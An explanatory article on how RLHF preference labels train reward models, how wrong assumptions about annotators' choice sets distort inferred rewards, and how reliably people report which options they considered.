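# Asking annotators which alternatives they considered, and why, to improve AI feedback data

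## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Companies that build chatbots pay annotators to read pairs of replies and mark the better one, then use these marks, called preference labels, to train the chatbot. A preference label records which reply the annotator judged better, but not which other replies they had in mind or why they rejected those. Annotators could supply this information if asked. Whether it would improve the training data depends partly on machine learning and partly on how well people can report their own decisions.

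Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a refund after the deadline. Reply A refuses and reply B offers partial credit, both politely. The annotator picks B, and the label records "B over A".

### How comparisons train a reward model

In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the usual order of training. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and tune it on example conversations until it follows instructions. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to the annotators' labels. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, which should be higher for replies that people prefer. In the last stage, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. Annotators never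 see most of the replies scored in this stage, so the chatbot's training depends heavily on how the reward model extends their labels to new cases.

Training a model on preferences can require little human input. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, about 40 contractors wrote roughly 13,000 example answers and ranked candidate replies to roughly 33,000 prompts, according to the lecture notes *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). They ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

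Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The dominant one, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If r, the reward, stands for the logarithm of the strength, the rule becomes

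P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the better reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model initially scores the refusal at 0.5 and the credit at 0. It then gives the annotator's choice, the credit, a probability of only 38%, so training raises the credit's score and lowers the refusal's.

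The formula uses only the difference between the replies' scores. Adding ten to every score would leave its predictions unchanged, so the labels can't establish how high a score must be for a reply to count as good. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred reply is only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every reply shown is incorrect. Developers also discard some of the information they collect. Anthropic's early interface let annotators rate how strongly they preferred one reply on an eight-point scale, but training used only which reply they preferred.

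### Demonstrations and corrections

People can also teach a model by showing it what to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration as an example of the best behaviour, produced from scratch, and a correction as an improved version of something the model did. In the refund case, an annotator giving a demonstration sees only the customer's message and writes a reply offering partial credit. An annotator giving a correction sees reply A and edits it to offer the credit.

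A reward model can learn from both corrections and demonstrations through made-up comparisons. In their experiments with simulated robots and cars, Metz and colleagues treated each correction as better than the original behaviour and each demonstration as better than random behaviour. For language models, demonstrations are more often used directly for instruction tuning. Comparisons became the standard training data for reward models largely because judging answers is easier than writing them. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of the same course that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

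In a paired comparison, anyone who later reads the data can see which option was rejected, but in a demonstration or a correction, the alternatives exist only in the annotator's head. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all three kinds of feedback as choices from a choice set, which contains every option the person could have chosen in that situation. For a simple class of reward functions, one comparison cuts the space of candidates in half, leaving those that score the winner higher. A demonstration usually leaves fewer, because the person has implicitly preferred it to everything else they could have done. But the learning system has to guess what those other options were, and a bad guess can lead it to the wrong reward.

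The advantage of demonstrations also depends on how well people give them. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) varied the noise in a simulated person's choices. The system learned more from demonstrations than from comparisons when the simulated person chose well, but less when the choices were very noisy.

### Why a label is thin

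A comparison between two replies has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to derive a minimum number of comparisons that any ranking procedure needs. Ten replies to one prompt can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and identifying one of these rankings takes about 22 bits, so it requires at least 22 comparisons. Many labels carry less than one bit. If nine in ten annotators would choose the credit over the refusal, a label on that pair carries a little under half a bit on average.

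Developers can make up for how little each label records by collecting more labels, but only up to a point, because quite different rewards can lead to the same choices. Here are three guesses at what the annotator in the refund case values, with invented scores. The scores also cover reply C, a one-line message granting the full refund, which the annotator was not shown.

| What the annotator values | r(A), refusal | r(B), partial credit | r(C), full refund |
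|---|---|---|---|
| More money back for the customer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A concrete offer that keeps to the shop's policy | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A longer reply | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, B scores exactly 1 point higher than A, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives B the same 73% chance of being preferred. No number of labels on this pair would distinguish the rows, but of the chatbots trained on them, one would refund everybody, one would offer credit, and one would ramble. Comparing B with C would distinguish the first row from the second, but only if someone had generated C.

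Better coverage removes this ambiguity, but not all ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that several reward functions can fit comparisons or demonstrations equally well, even with infinite data. According to the paper, this is often harmless because the remaining functions may all favour the same behaviour. It causes harm when they favour different behaviour, as in the table.

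The language model that a reward model is built from can determine the reward where the preference labels don't. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built from two open language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama versions tended to favour words related to agency (roughly, achievement), while the Gemma versions tended to favour words related to communion (roughly, closeness to others). More preference data narrowed the gap, but in one family of reward models it was still striking after more than 630,000 preferences. That may be partly because the training method for that family deliberately preserved much of the original language model.

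Labels also can't show an annotator's preferences about features that both replies share. A and B are both polite, so this pair cannot show whether the annotator cares about politeness. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that this limits whole datasets. Two of the datasets they studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's replies came from a single model that was asked for diverse values, and they differed in substance.

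A label also depends on what the annotator noticed. Suppose B's credit expires within a week, but the clause that says so is one most people skim. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models such cases by multiplying the true difference in reward by a factor for attention. When attention is zero and nothing else influences the choice, the labels split evenly and hold no information about the reward. A reward model trained on them would score the two replies as about equally good. Halving the attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find out which reply is better.

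Xing also looked for traces of this in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. A small part of the voting pattern was circular: one model tended to do better against a second than a single score per model would predict, as did the second against a third and the third against the first. By Xing's measure, this circular part made up 4.2% of the pattern, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. That is decent evidence against a single score per model, but weak evidence about attention, because pooling votes from many people and prompts can also produce circular patterns.

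### What else an annotator can report

Developers could ask annotators to list the options they weighed, give their reasons, think aloud while judging, or recall their thoughts afterwards. These requests overlap, since someone who thinks aloud will usually mention both options and reasons.

When asked about options, the annotator says they also thought of a full refund (C) and dismissed it as against policy. This is a stated consideration, meaning an option the person says they weighed. Stated considerations may differ from the consideration set, the options in the choice set that the person did weigh, because people forget options and may come up with new ones when asked. Strictly, C was never in the comparison's choice set, because the annotator could not have clicked on it. It would have been if they had been writing the reply themselves. Either way, if the remark is true, the first row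 of the table is wrong, and no label on A and B could have shown that.

A rationale is the reason an annotator gives for a judgement, whether as free text, a list of points or marked passages. Here the reason is that B "offers something concrete". This is evidence against the third row, where length decides, but it fits both of the first two, since a full refund is concrete too. What a reason omits can also be informative. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses the example of someone foraging for mushrooms who says they prefer one for its colour and shape, which implies that its weight does not matter to them. Similarly, an annotator who mentions only the concrete offer may care little about length. Part of the Community Alignment data already includes written explanations, though Lambert describes written feedback in general as richer but harder to collect, and says developers seldom use it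 extensively.

In a think-aloud report, the annotator speaks or types their thoughts while making the judgement. They might say, "A is polite, but it's just a no. Could we give the money back? No, that's against policy. B at least offers something concrete." This report shows that the annotator considered a full refund before settling on B, and rejected it because of the policy. However, thinking aloud may change the judgement itself, an effect psychologists call reactivity.

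An annotator gives a retrospective report after choosing a response. When asked what went through their mind, they might say, "I thought about a full refund, but policy doesn't allow it, so I went with the one that offered something concrete." If the annotator didn't expect the request, it can't have influenced their choice. But the report depends on memory, and the "so" may describe the order in which things happened or may be part of an explanation the annotator constructed when asked.

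All of this takes annotators' time, and the extra detail is not always worth collecting. Lambert recounts that Meta used the strength of annotators' preferences to train the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Asking annotators for more therefore raises two questions: whether their reports are accurate, and whether a reward model that learns from the reports scores new replies better than one that learns from the labels alone. The first question includes whether the annotator did weigh a full refund, and whether the concrete offer did decide the matter. Even an accurate report may give the reward model nothing useful to learn, as when an annotator admits to picking B because it was on the right-hand side of the screen.

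## How the set of available options changes what a choice means

What a choice reveals depends on the options the annotator rejected. Choosing partial credit over a refusal reveals less than choosing it over a refusal, a full refund and a replacement. A learning system that is wrong about the rejected options can draw a false conclusion from a sensible choice.

### Four sets of options

The choice set is everything the person could have chosen. In a comparison, that means the two replies, and when an annotator writes from scratch, it means every reply they could have written in the time allowed.

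The shown set contains the options put in front of the person. In a comparison it matches the choice set, but an annotator writing from scratch has no shown options. The noticed set contains the options the person became aware of by seeing or thinking of them. The consideration set contains the ones they then weighed. A shopper might walk past forty cereals, notice ten and consider two.

Some economic models account for the difference between the menu and the consideration set. In *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026), a person faces two options and considers only the first, only the second, or both, in which case they take the one they like better. Suppose 30% of buyers consider only the first option and the rest consider both. The first option then gets most of the sales even if only 29% of the buyers who compare the two prefer it, so sales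 figures alone would make it look as if most buyers prefer it.

People can also notice an option but miss what matters about it, like the annotator who skims past the clause saying the credit expires. Xing shows that we can't use labels alone to distinguish a pair where this happened from one whose replies really are close in value.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, reply X is truly best, Y second and Z worst, but X's advantages are subtle while Y's advantage over Z is obvious. Annotators might choose X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% of the time, and Y over Z 88% of the time. The majority is right in every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put Y first because its large win over Z outweighs X's two narrow wins.

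### The reward-rational choice model

The model that Jeon and colleagues use to treat many kinds of feedback as choices has an explicit place for the choice set. Call the set C, the option the person chose c, and the reward function r. The probability of the choice is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A formula of this shape is known as a softmax. With two replies and β = 1, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

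The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best. If two options' rewards differ by 1, a person with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time.

The grounding function ψ translates feedback into behaviour that a reward function can score. Comparisons need no translation. Switching off a robot does, because a reward function has no score for pressing a button. Jeon and colleagues map "press" to the robot stopping where it is, and "don't press" to the robot carrying on as planned. Someone who presses the button therefore prefers stopping to what the robot was about to do.

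The learner starts with a belief about each candidate reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule, multiplying the belief by the probability that the function gives to the observed choice. The choice set C affects this probability through the sum in its denominator. Adding an option to C makes the person's actual choice less probable under any reward function that favours the new option, so the learner's belief in that function falls.

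A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. A robot that includes "stand still" among the things the person could have said will conclude that they want it to move.

Researchers still use this model, and they have some freedom in how they define the set of options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a demonstration as a series of choices, each made from the actions available at that moment, rather than as a single choice among whole paths.

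### The peanut example

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the learner is wrong about C, the set of options the person chose from. In its first example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts, an expensive one with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

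To illustrate the size of the mistake with invented numbers, suppose the robot thinks the shopper is equally likely to value packaging or quantity. The packet that offers what the shopper values has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β = 2.

If both packets are in C, a shopper who values packaging buys the flashy one with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88. A shopper who values quantity buys it with probability 0.12. After seeing the purchase, the robot's belief that the shopper values packaging is

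(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

If the robot knows that the shopper saw only the flashy packet, C has one member. Either kind of shopper would then buy it with probability 1, so the robot's belief stays at 0.5.

More data makes the mistake worse. If the shopper buys the flashy packet on three trips and never notices the other, the robot that assumes they saw both assigns a 99.8% probability to their valuing packaging. Even vague information about which packets the shopper saw reduces the error. After one purchase, a robot that assumes a 50% chance that the shopper saw both packets puts that probability at 63%, compared with 88% for the robot that assumes they saw both. An annotator's account of their options could therefore be useful even if it isn't fully reliable, though how accurately people give such accounts is a separate question.

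Staying at 0.5 is only correct if what the shopper notices is unrelated to what they value. *Quantile restrictions* makes a similar assumption, that consideration sets are independent of how much people like the options. But someone who likes flashy packaging may also look out for it, in which case noticing only the flashy packet is weak evidence that they value packaging. Similarly, the alternatives that come to mind when an annotator writes a reply probably reflect what the annotator cares about.

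### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classify a learner's errors about the choice set with a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the best option, judged by the person's own values, was available to the person (A) or exists only in the learner's assumed set (B). The number is 1 if the assumed set only leaves out real options, 2 if it only adds false ones, and 3 if it does both. B1 can't occur, because a set that only leaves out options can't contain one the person lacked.

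They exclude cases in which the person does something outside the assumed set, because the learner can then detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on safe behaviour.

| Class | Learner's assumed set | Where the best option is | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | In both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | In both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some options, adds others | In both sets | −0.001 |
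| B2 | Too large | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves out some options, adds others | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

The regrets in the table come from experiments in which a simulated robot crosses a 20 × 20 grid to a goal in the far corner. Some squares contain lava, and every step carries a penalty. The robot sees a simulated person's path and has to infer how much they mind lava and delay. The person always shows the best path in their real set of options, but the robot interprets it using the assumed set. Regret is how much less of the person's true reward the robot then earns than if it had known the real set. It can be negative because assuming a wrong set sometimes happens to bring the robot's estimate closer to the person's true reward.

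B3 is the most harmful because it can make the person's choice look like the worst one available. Suppose the person has two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes a set of options that omits the worse path and includes several short, lava-free ones the person couldn't take. The chosen path is the longest in that set and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

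In B2 the assumed set still contains whatever the person rejected, so the robot has at least one true comparison to learn from, unless the person had only one option. For example, if the peanut shopper wanted quantity, the error is B2, but they bought the worst packet in the robot's assumed set, so the robot learned the opposite of what they wanted.

The B3 average can mislead because one run, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it. Each class had 24 runs, and the median regret in every class was zero, so getting the set wrong often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. B3 errors seem to cause high regret in rare cases rather than some regret in most.

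The choice sets in these runs were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tested one plausible human bias. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, because many people take "goal" to mean the end. The robot also considered a path that avoids all the lava but never reaches the goal. This path was better under the true reward, but the person never considered it and instead showed a long path through some lava. The robot assumed the person had rejected the lava-free path, and its regret was 0.666, almost three times the B2 average.

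The experiments show how much an error about the choice set can matter. But they had no human participants, so they can't show that asking people which options they considered would fix such errors.

### When the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors about the choice set do no harm on average, under two main assumptions. The first is that the errors are symmetric, so a learner is as likely to assume set Y when the true set is X as to assume X when the true set is Y. The second is that the person would make the same choice from either set.

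To prove this, let R(X) be how well the robot does after interpreting a given choice as made from set X. If X is the real set and the robot assumes Y, its regret is R(X) − R(Y). If Y is the real set and the robot assumes X, its regret is R(Y) − R(X). These two cases are equally likely and their regrets sum to zero, so the expected regret is zero.

The argument depends on the assumption that the person would choose the same thing from either set. Otherwise, the two regrets concern different choices and needn't cancel. The assumption holds throughout class A, where both sets contain the best option and the simulated person picks it. Since swapping the sets also turns A1 into A2 and vice versa, the averages for the two classes mirror each other. The assumption fails in class B, where a shopper who wants more peanuts would have bought the dull packet had they seen it.

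The symmetry assumption is also doubtful outside a simulation, because a designer who assumes that people see every option will always err by making the set too large.

When collecting feedback, the options that matter most are those the annotator would have chosen but never thought of. Annotators can't list these, but a list of the options they did consider still helps. If a full refund isn't on that list, the learner has a reason not to treat the refund as an option the annotator rejected.

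### Assume a large set, or check with the person

Freedman and colleagues suggest two remedies but tested neither. A designer can err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. Or the robot can look for choices that seem unrealistic given the options it assumes were available, and check those options with the person.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for the opposite of the first remedy. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills some coffee. A robot that assumes they could have carried it perfectly will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

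Their robot instead compares the person's demonstration with alternatives that the person could almost certainly have produced. It generates these by adding small errors to the demonstration, using fewer joystick commands, and holding the commands steadier. Most of these alternatives spill more coffee than the demonstration did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

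Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks their best option, assuming too large a set of options can make the learner certain of the wrong reward, while assuming too small a set can, at worst, teach it nothing. The peanut example shows the same trade-off. The robot that assumed both packets were visible moved to 0.88, while the one that counted a single packet stayed at 0.5. But if the shopper did see both packets, the second robot ignores real evidence.

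In a user study, ten students taught a robot arm three tasks. The small-set method recovered their aims more accurately than a method that assumed they could give any demonstration. But the sample was small, and the researchers designed all three tasks so that users couldn't show what they wanted, the conditions in which assuming a large set works worst.

The two recommendations are more compatible than they seem, because assuming a large set of options is fairly safe when the person's best option was available, as in A2, and risky when it wasn't, as in B2. For example, an annotator with two minutes per reply may write a curt one because they ran out of time. A learner that assumes the annotator could have written anything will infer that they like curt replies.

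The two groups disagree about how oversized sets affect the robot's confidence. In Freedman and colleagues' grids, these sets tended to make the robot underconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey found that they made it overconfident, both in their proof and in simulations with noisier choosers. The direction of the error probably depends on which options the designer wrongly adds.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) extended the idea of learning from nearby alternatives. The robot learns to score a person's demonstrations and corrections above slightly altered versions of them, and also learns from rankings. In simulations and a user study, the method learned tasks more accurately than existing ones, particularly when the task was new or unexpected.

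Waiting for people to reveal their choice set as they teach is easier than the second remedy, checking with them, but Jonnavittula and Losey show why it fails. Suppose a user can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5. Even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen the cup flipped is at most 29%. People teaching a robot show it what they want, which reveals little about what else they could have done.

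More recent robots do ask questions, but about features of the task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, which is low when the person's demonstrations are inconsistent about that feature, and the robot then asks about the features with low β. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks the person to compare pairs chosen to settle the features their teaching left unclear, and tells them which features to attend to when answering. In simulation, choosing pairs this way beat standard methods by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the targeted pairs and the explanations of what to attend to each improved what the robot learned, and using both worked better than using either alone.

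This is good evidence that directing people's attention improves their next answer. But it doesn't show which options they considered for their previous answer, so this work doesn't test Freedman and colleagues' suggestion of checking the choice set.

### Judging against a reply that nobody wrote

Annotators may also compare the replies they see with one they weren't shown. Suppose an annotator thinks the customer deserves a full refund (reply C in the earlier example) but sees only the refusal, A, and the partial credit, B. They pick B because it is closer to the full refund.

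The missing ideal, C, doesn't affect this label. If C has value V, then A falls short of it by V − r(A) and B by V − r(B). The difference between these shortfalls is r(B) − r(A), which doesn't depend on V. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives the same probability as before, and the choice set is still just A and B.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, worked out when this cancellation holds. They model people as judging behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. In tasks without chance events, this model makes the same predictions as one based on total reward when both options start from the same situation and run to the end. Two complete replies to one message come close to meeting those conditions.

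Under the shortfall model, a choice between unfinished behaviours depends on how well each could still end. Suppose an annotator compares two half-finished refund conversations. In one, the chatbot has found the order; in the other, it has annoyed the customer, who may leave. Both have a reward of 0 so far. If the best possible ending is worth 1 from the first position and 0.2 from the second, the shortfall model gives the first conversation a 69% chance of being preferred, while adding up rewards gives it 50%.

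Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between paths in a simple delivery game and found that the shortfall model predicted them better than the assumption that people just add up the rewards. Even so, many systems that learn from human preferences make that assumption, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

The wording of the question also affects what people judge a path against. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar game and varied the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people slightly towards adding up the rewards. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards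 judging by shortfall.

A reply that was never written matters much more when the annotator rates only one reply. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected it to do. The researchers therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one, even if the expected behaviour never occurred. For example, a thumbs-down on a reply offering partial credit could come from someone who expected a full refund or from someone who expected a refusal. The rating alone doesn't show whether the model should learn to offer more money or less.

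A reward function can also include an annotator's ideal reply. *PAL* (2024) represents a user's ideal reply to each prompt as a point in a mathematical space and scores actual replies by how closely they match it. It learns both the ideal and the scoring from comparisons. On this view, an ideal reply is part of what the annotator values, and a developer could learn a good deal by asking about it.

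The developer would still have to record the answer correctly. Suppose the annotator who wanted a full refund mentions it, and the developer adds that reply, C, to the choice set as an option that lost to B. With the earlier table's scores, β = 1, and even odds on whether the annotator wants more money for the customer or an offer within policy, the probability the learner assigns to "more money" falls from 0.5 to 0.27, although that is what the annotator wanted. This is a B2 error. But if the annotator had considered a full refund and rejected it as against policy, the same update would have been in the right direction. So a developer who asks which other replies an annotator had in mind also needs to ask whether the annotator would have chosen any of them over B.

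## How accurately people report the options they considered

Annotators can report which options they considered only if they know and remember. Since at least the 1970s, market researchers have asked shoppers which products they considered, because companies want to know whether shoppers rejected a product or never thought about it. The results are the best available guide to how far developers could trust annotators' answers.

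### Stated, visual and inferred consideration

Researchers measure stated consideration by asking shoppers to list the products they considered, tick them on a list, or rate how seriously they considered each one. They measure visual consideration from eye movements, assuming that people look longer, or later, at products they are still weighing. They estimate inferred consideration by fitting a statistical model to choices alone. If a shopper buys a detergent mostly when the shop displays it prominently, researchers may infer that the display affects whether the shopper thinks of it at all.

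All of these measures of consideration are indirect. People can look at a product without weighing it, and a model of how they choose can be wrong. If two measures give different results, that alone doesn't show which is wrong.

Asking annotators which options they considered may reveal little when there are very few options. In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, people chose among three snacks, and all three affected what they did. An annotator comparing two replies probably weighs both. Asking should be more useful when an annotator ranks nine replies or writes one from scratch.

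### What happens when people leave options out

People asked later which options they considered may name only those they came close to choosing. In *Statistical properties of consideration sets*, Carson and Louviere (2014) start from this premise and work out what happens when a researcher treats the answer as complete.

Suppose an annotator replies to the refund request, then lists the alternatives they considered and scores each one. Replies with a concrete offer tend to score higher. A vague reply gets onto the list only if it has something else in its favour, such as an unusually kind tone. The listed vague replies are therefore better than most vague replies, so comparing them with the concrete ones makes a concrete offer look less important than it is. Economists call this sample selection bias.

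To calculate its size, let an option's utility, the economists' equivalent of reward, be U = βX + ε, where X is a feature, such as how concrete the offer is, and β is its effect. The term ε covers everything the researcher hasn't measured and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. People report an option only if U is above a cutoff, C.

Now let α = (C − βX) / σ. This is how many standard deviations the cutoff lies above the average utility of options with that value of X. Among the options people report, average utility is

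βX + σλ(α), where λ(α) = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α)).

φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α, and Φ(α) is the area to its left. The term σλ(α) is a bonus that comes from dropping the weakest options. As βX rises, more options clear the cutoff, so the bonus gets smaller and cancels part of the feature's true effect. What the researcher sees is not β but

β[1 − δ(α)], where δ(α) = λ(α)[λ(α) − α].

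Since δ(α) is always between 0 and 1, the effect shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign.

If the cutoff equals the average utility, people report half of the options. Then α = 0, φ(0) = 0.399 and 1 − Φ(0) = 0.5, which gives λ = 0.798 and δ = 0.798² = 0.637, so only about 36% of the true effect remains. Even if people report 84% of the options, only 63% of the effect remains. If they report 16%, 20% remains.

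The formula assumes that the researcher can see how much people value each reported option. Usually the researcher sees only which option they chose, but a similar bias appears in that case too. Carson and Louviere simulated 200 consumers choosing from 25 options with three features. When the analysis kept only the options above a high cutoff, about four per consumer, the estimated effects of the features fell by 39% to 51%.

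If every effect shrank by the same proportion, a reward model would still rank replies correctly and only underestimate the gaps between them. Carson and Louviere report that the ratios between effects stayed roughly constant in this simulation, though in their figures one ratio rose from 1.43 to 1.79. In their second simulation, where the features had curved effects, the ratios clearly changed. Curved effects are common in writing. For example, a reply can be too short or too long, and if annotators list only alternatives of about the right length, length will seem not to matter.

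The same thing happens when people rule options out by price. If a shopper dismisses everything above a certain price and accurately reports what is left, the prices on that list hardly vary. Price then seems unimportant, though it may have largely determined the purchase. Researchers therefore usually learn more from an option outside the reported set than from one inside it.

The effect on confidence intervals is harder to predict because either of two opposing influences can be larger. Cutting off the low utilities makes the remaining ones look less variable than they are, which makes the intervals too narrow. But the remaining options also resemble each other, which makes the effects harder to estimate and the intervals wider.

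Carson and Louviere show that the bias usually gets worse if people draw up a shortlist by one set of criteria and choose from it by another. They accept that people may choose this way, which some researchers would give as a reason to analyse the shortlist in its own right. Suppose shoppers tend to rule out expensive products, then slightly prefer the more expensive of those left. An analysis of the shortlist alone can find that shoppers strongly dislike high prices when choosing from it, even though they mildly like them at that stage. The bias disappears in special cases, such as when people apply a single yes-or-no rule without error. For example, if an annotator rejects every reply that breaks shop policy and lists all the others, researchers can still use the list to estimate how much the annotator values tone or brevity, but not how much they value the policy.

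All of this is theory and simulation, and Carson and Louviere didn't test how often people omit unlikely options. The harm they describe also comes from discarding the unreported options. They recommend keeping those options, or at least the chosen option and a random sample of the rest. That is easy when a shop has a list of everything on its shelves, but when an annotator writes a reply, nobody has a list of the options they didn't report.

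### What people looked at and what they said

In *Seen but not considered?*, Edenbrandt, Lagerkvist and colleagues (2022) compared people's reports with their eye movements. In a laboratory in Denmark, 104 participants each made 40 choices between nine kinds of minced meat, ranging from beef and lamb to a mixture of pork and soy, and had to pick one every time. The screen showed all nine in a three-by-three grid, with each one's price, carbon footprint, production method and animal-welfare rating.

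Afterwards, the researchers asked them in a questionnaire, "How often did you seriously consider the following meat types?" Participants answered on a five-point scale from "never" to "always", and the researchers counted only "never" as not considered. They asked only once, at the end, because asking after every choice might have changed where people looked.

Participants looked at all but 3.6% of the products on display, so a glance could not serve as a sign of consideration. The researchers instead measured each product's share of the total looking time, how late in the choice the person last looked at it, and these two numbers multiplied together. They reasoned that people stop looking at products they have ruled out.

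They then fitted a model that divides people into those who weigh every product and those who screen out some kinds of meat and give less weight to those products' details. The estimated share of participants who screened was 34% based on looking time, 40% based on the time of the last look, and 47% based on the questionnaire.

Looking time also predicted choices slightly better than the questionnaire did. On choices held back for testing, a model with no information about consideration assigned an average probability of 27% to the product people picked. Adding the questionnaire raised this to 29%, and adding looking time raised it to 31%. But looking time had an advantage, because the eye-tracker recorded it for every choice, while the questionnaire collected only one answer per meat for all 40 choices.

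Surprisingly, people who said they never considered veal looked at it more often than people who said they did, averaging 7.8 separate looks against 6.7. The same was true of pork and of a beef and soy mixture. Chicken showed the opposite pattern, and the other five kinds showed no reliable difference.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. It comes from comparing different people, and someone whose eyes move around a lot will look more often at everything. Share of looking time corrects for that, and by this measure only pork still showed the reversal, while lamb and one of the beef and pork mixtures showed the expected pattern. With so many comparisons, a few would also reach significance by chance. There is stronger evidence that people's answers had little to do with where they had looked.

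Edenbrandt and colleagues suggest that "never considered" partly meant "didn't like". A participant who studies the veal and turns it down has considered it, and might have bought it at a lower price, but may still say that they never seriously considered it. Familiarity probably affected the answers too. All but one participant said they considered beef, but only 53% said so of the beef and soy mixture, which Danish shops didn't sell at the time. The researchers add that people may simply have forgotten what they considered, or never have been aware of it.

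If people's reports of which options they considered partly reflect their preferences, a researcher who uses those reports to explain choices is partly using preferences to explain preferences. Economists call this endogeneity. Capurso, Hess and Dekker (2021), in *Stated consideration and attribute thresholds in mode choice models*, note that researchers are advised against using the reports directly as an explanatory variable. Some instead treat a report as an imperfect sign of an unobserved tendency to consider the option.

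The same mistake is possible with annotators. One who says "I didn't consider refusing" may mean that refusing never crossed their mind, or that they thought about it and found it unacceptable. In the second case, a developer who removes the refusal from the choice set discards evidence that the annotator dislikes refusals. Carson and Louviere describe an older method that treats every option inside the stated set as preferred to every option outside it. This is sound as long as the same preferences determine both the shortlist and the final choice, but it would be wrong for a reply that the annotator didn't think of.

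### Checking reports against choices

Stated consideration agrees better with inferred consideration. In *Retrieving Unobserved Consideration Sets from Household Panel Data* (van Nierop, Paap and colleagues, 2005), 55 graduate students made ten weekly choices of laundry detergent from a picture of a supermarket shelf. The researchers varied prices, promotions, and each brand's position and shelf space. After choosing, the students rated on sliders how seriously they had considered each brand and how acceptable they found it.

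The researchers then fitted a model to the choices without using the students' answers. In the model, shelf space, displays and past consideration determine which brands a person considers, and the person then picks the brand they value most from that set. The model's estimates of which brands each student considered had an average correlation of 0.68 with the students' answers. When both were rounded to "considered" or "not considered", they agreed in 78% of cases.

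The students put about two-thirds of the brands outside their consideration sets, so always predicting "out" would have been right 66% of the time. Random predictions with the same share of "in" as the model's would have agreed with the students 55% of the time. The model's actual agreement rate was about halfway between 55% and 100%.

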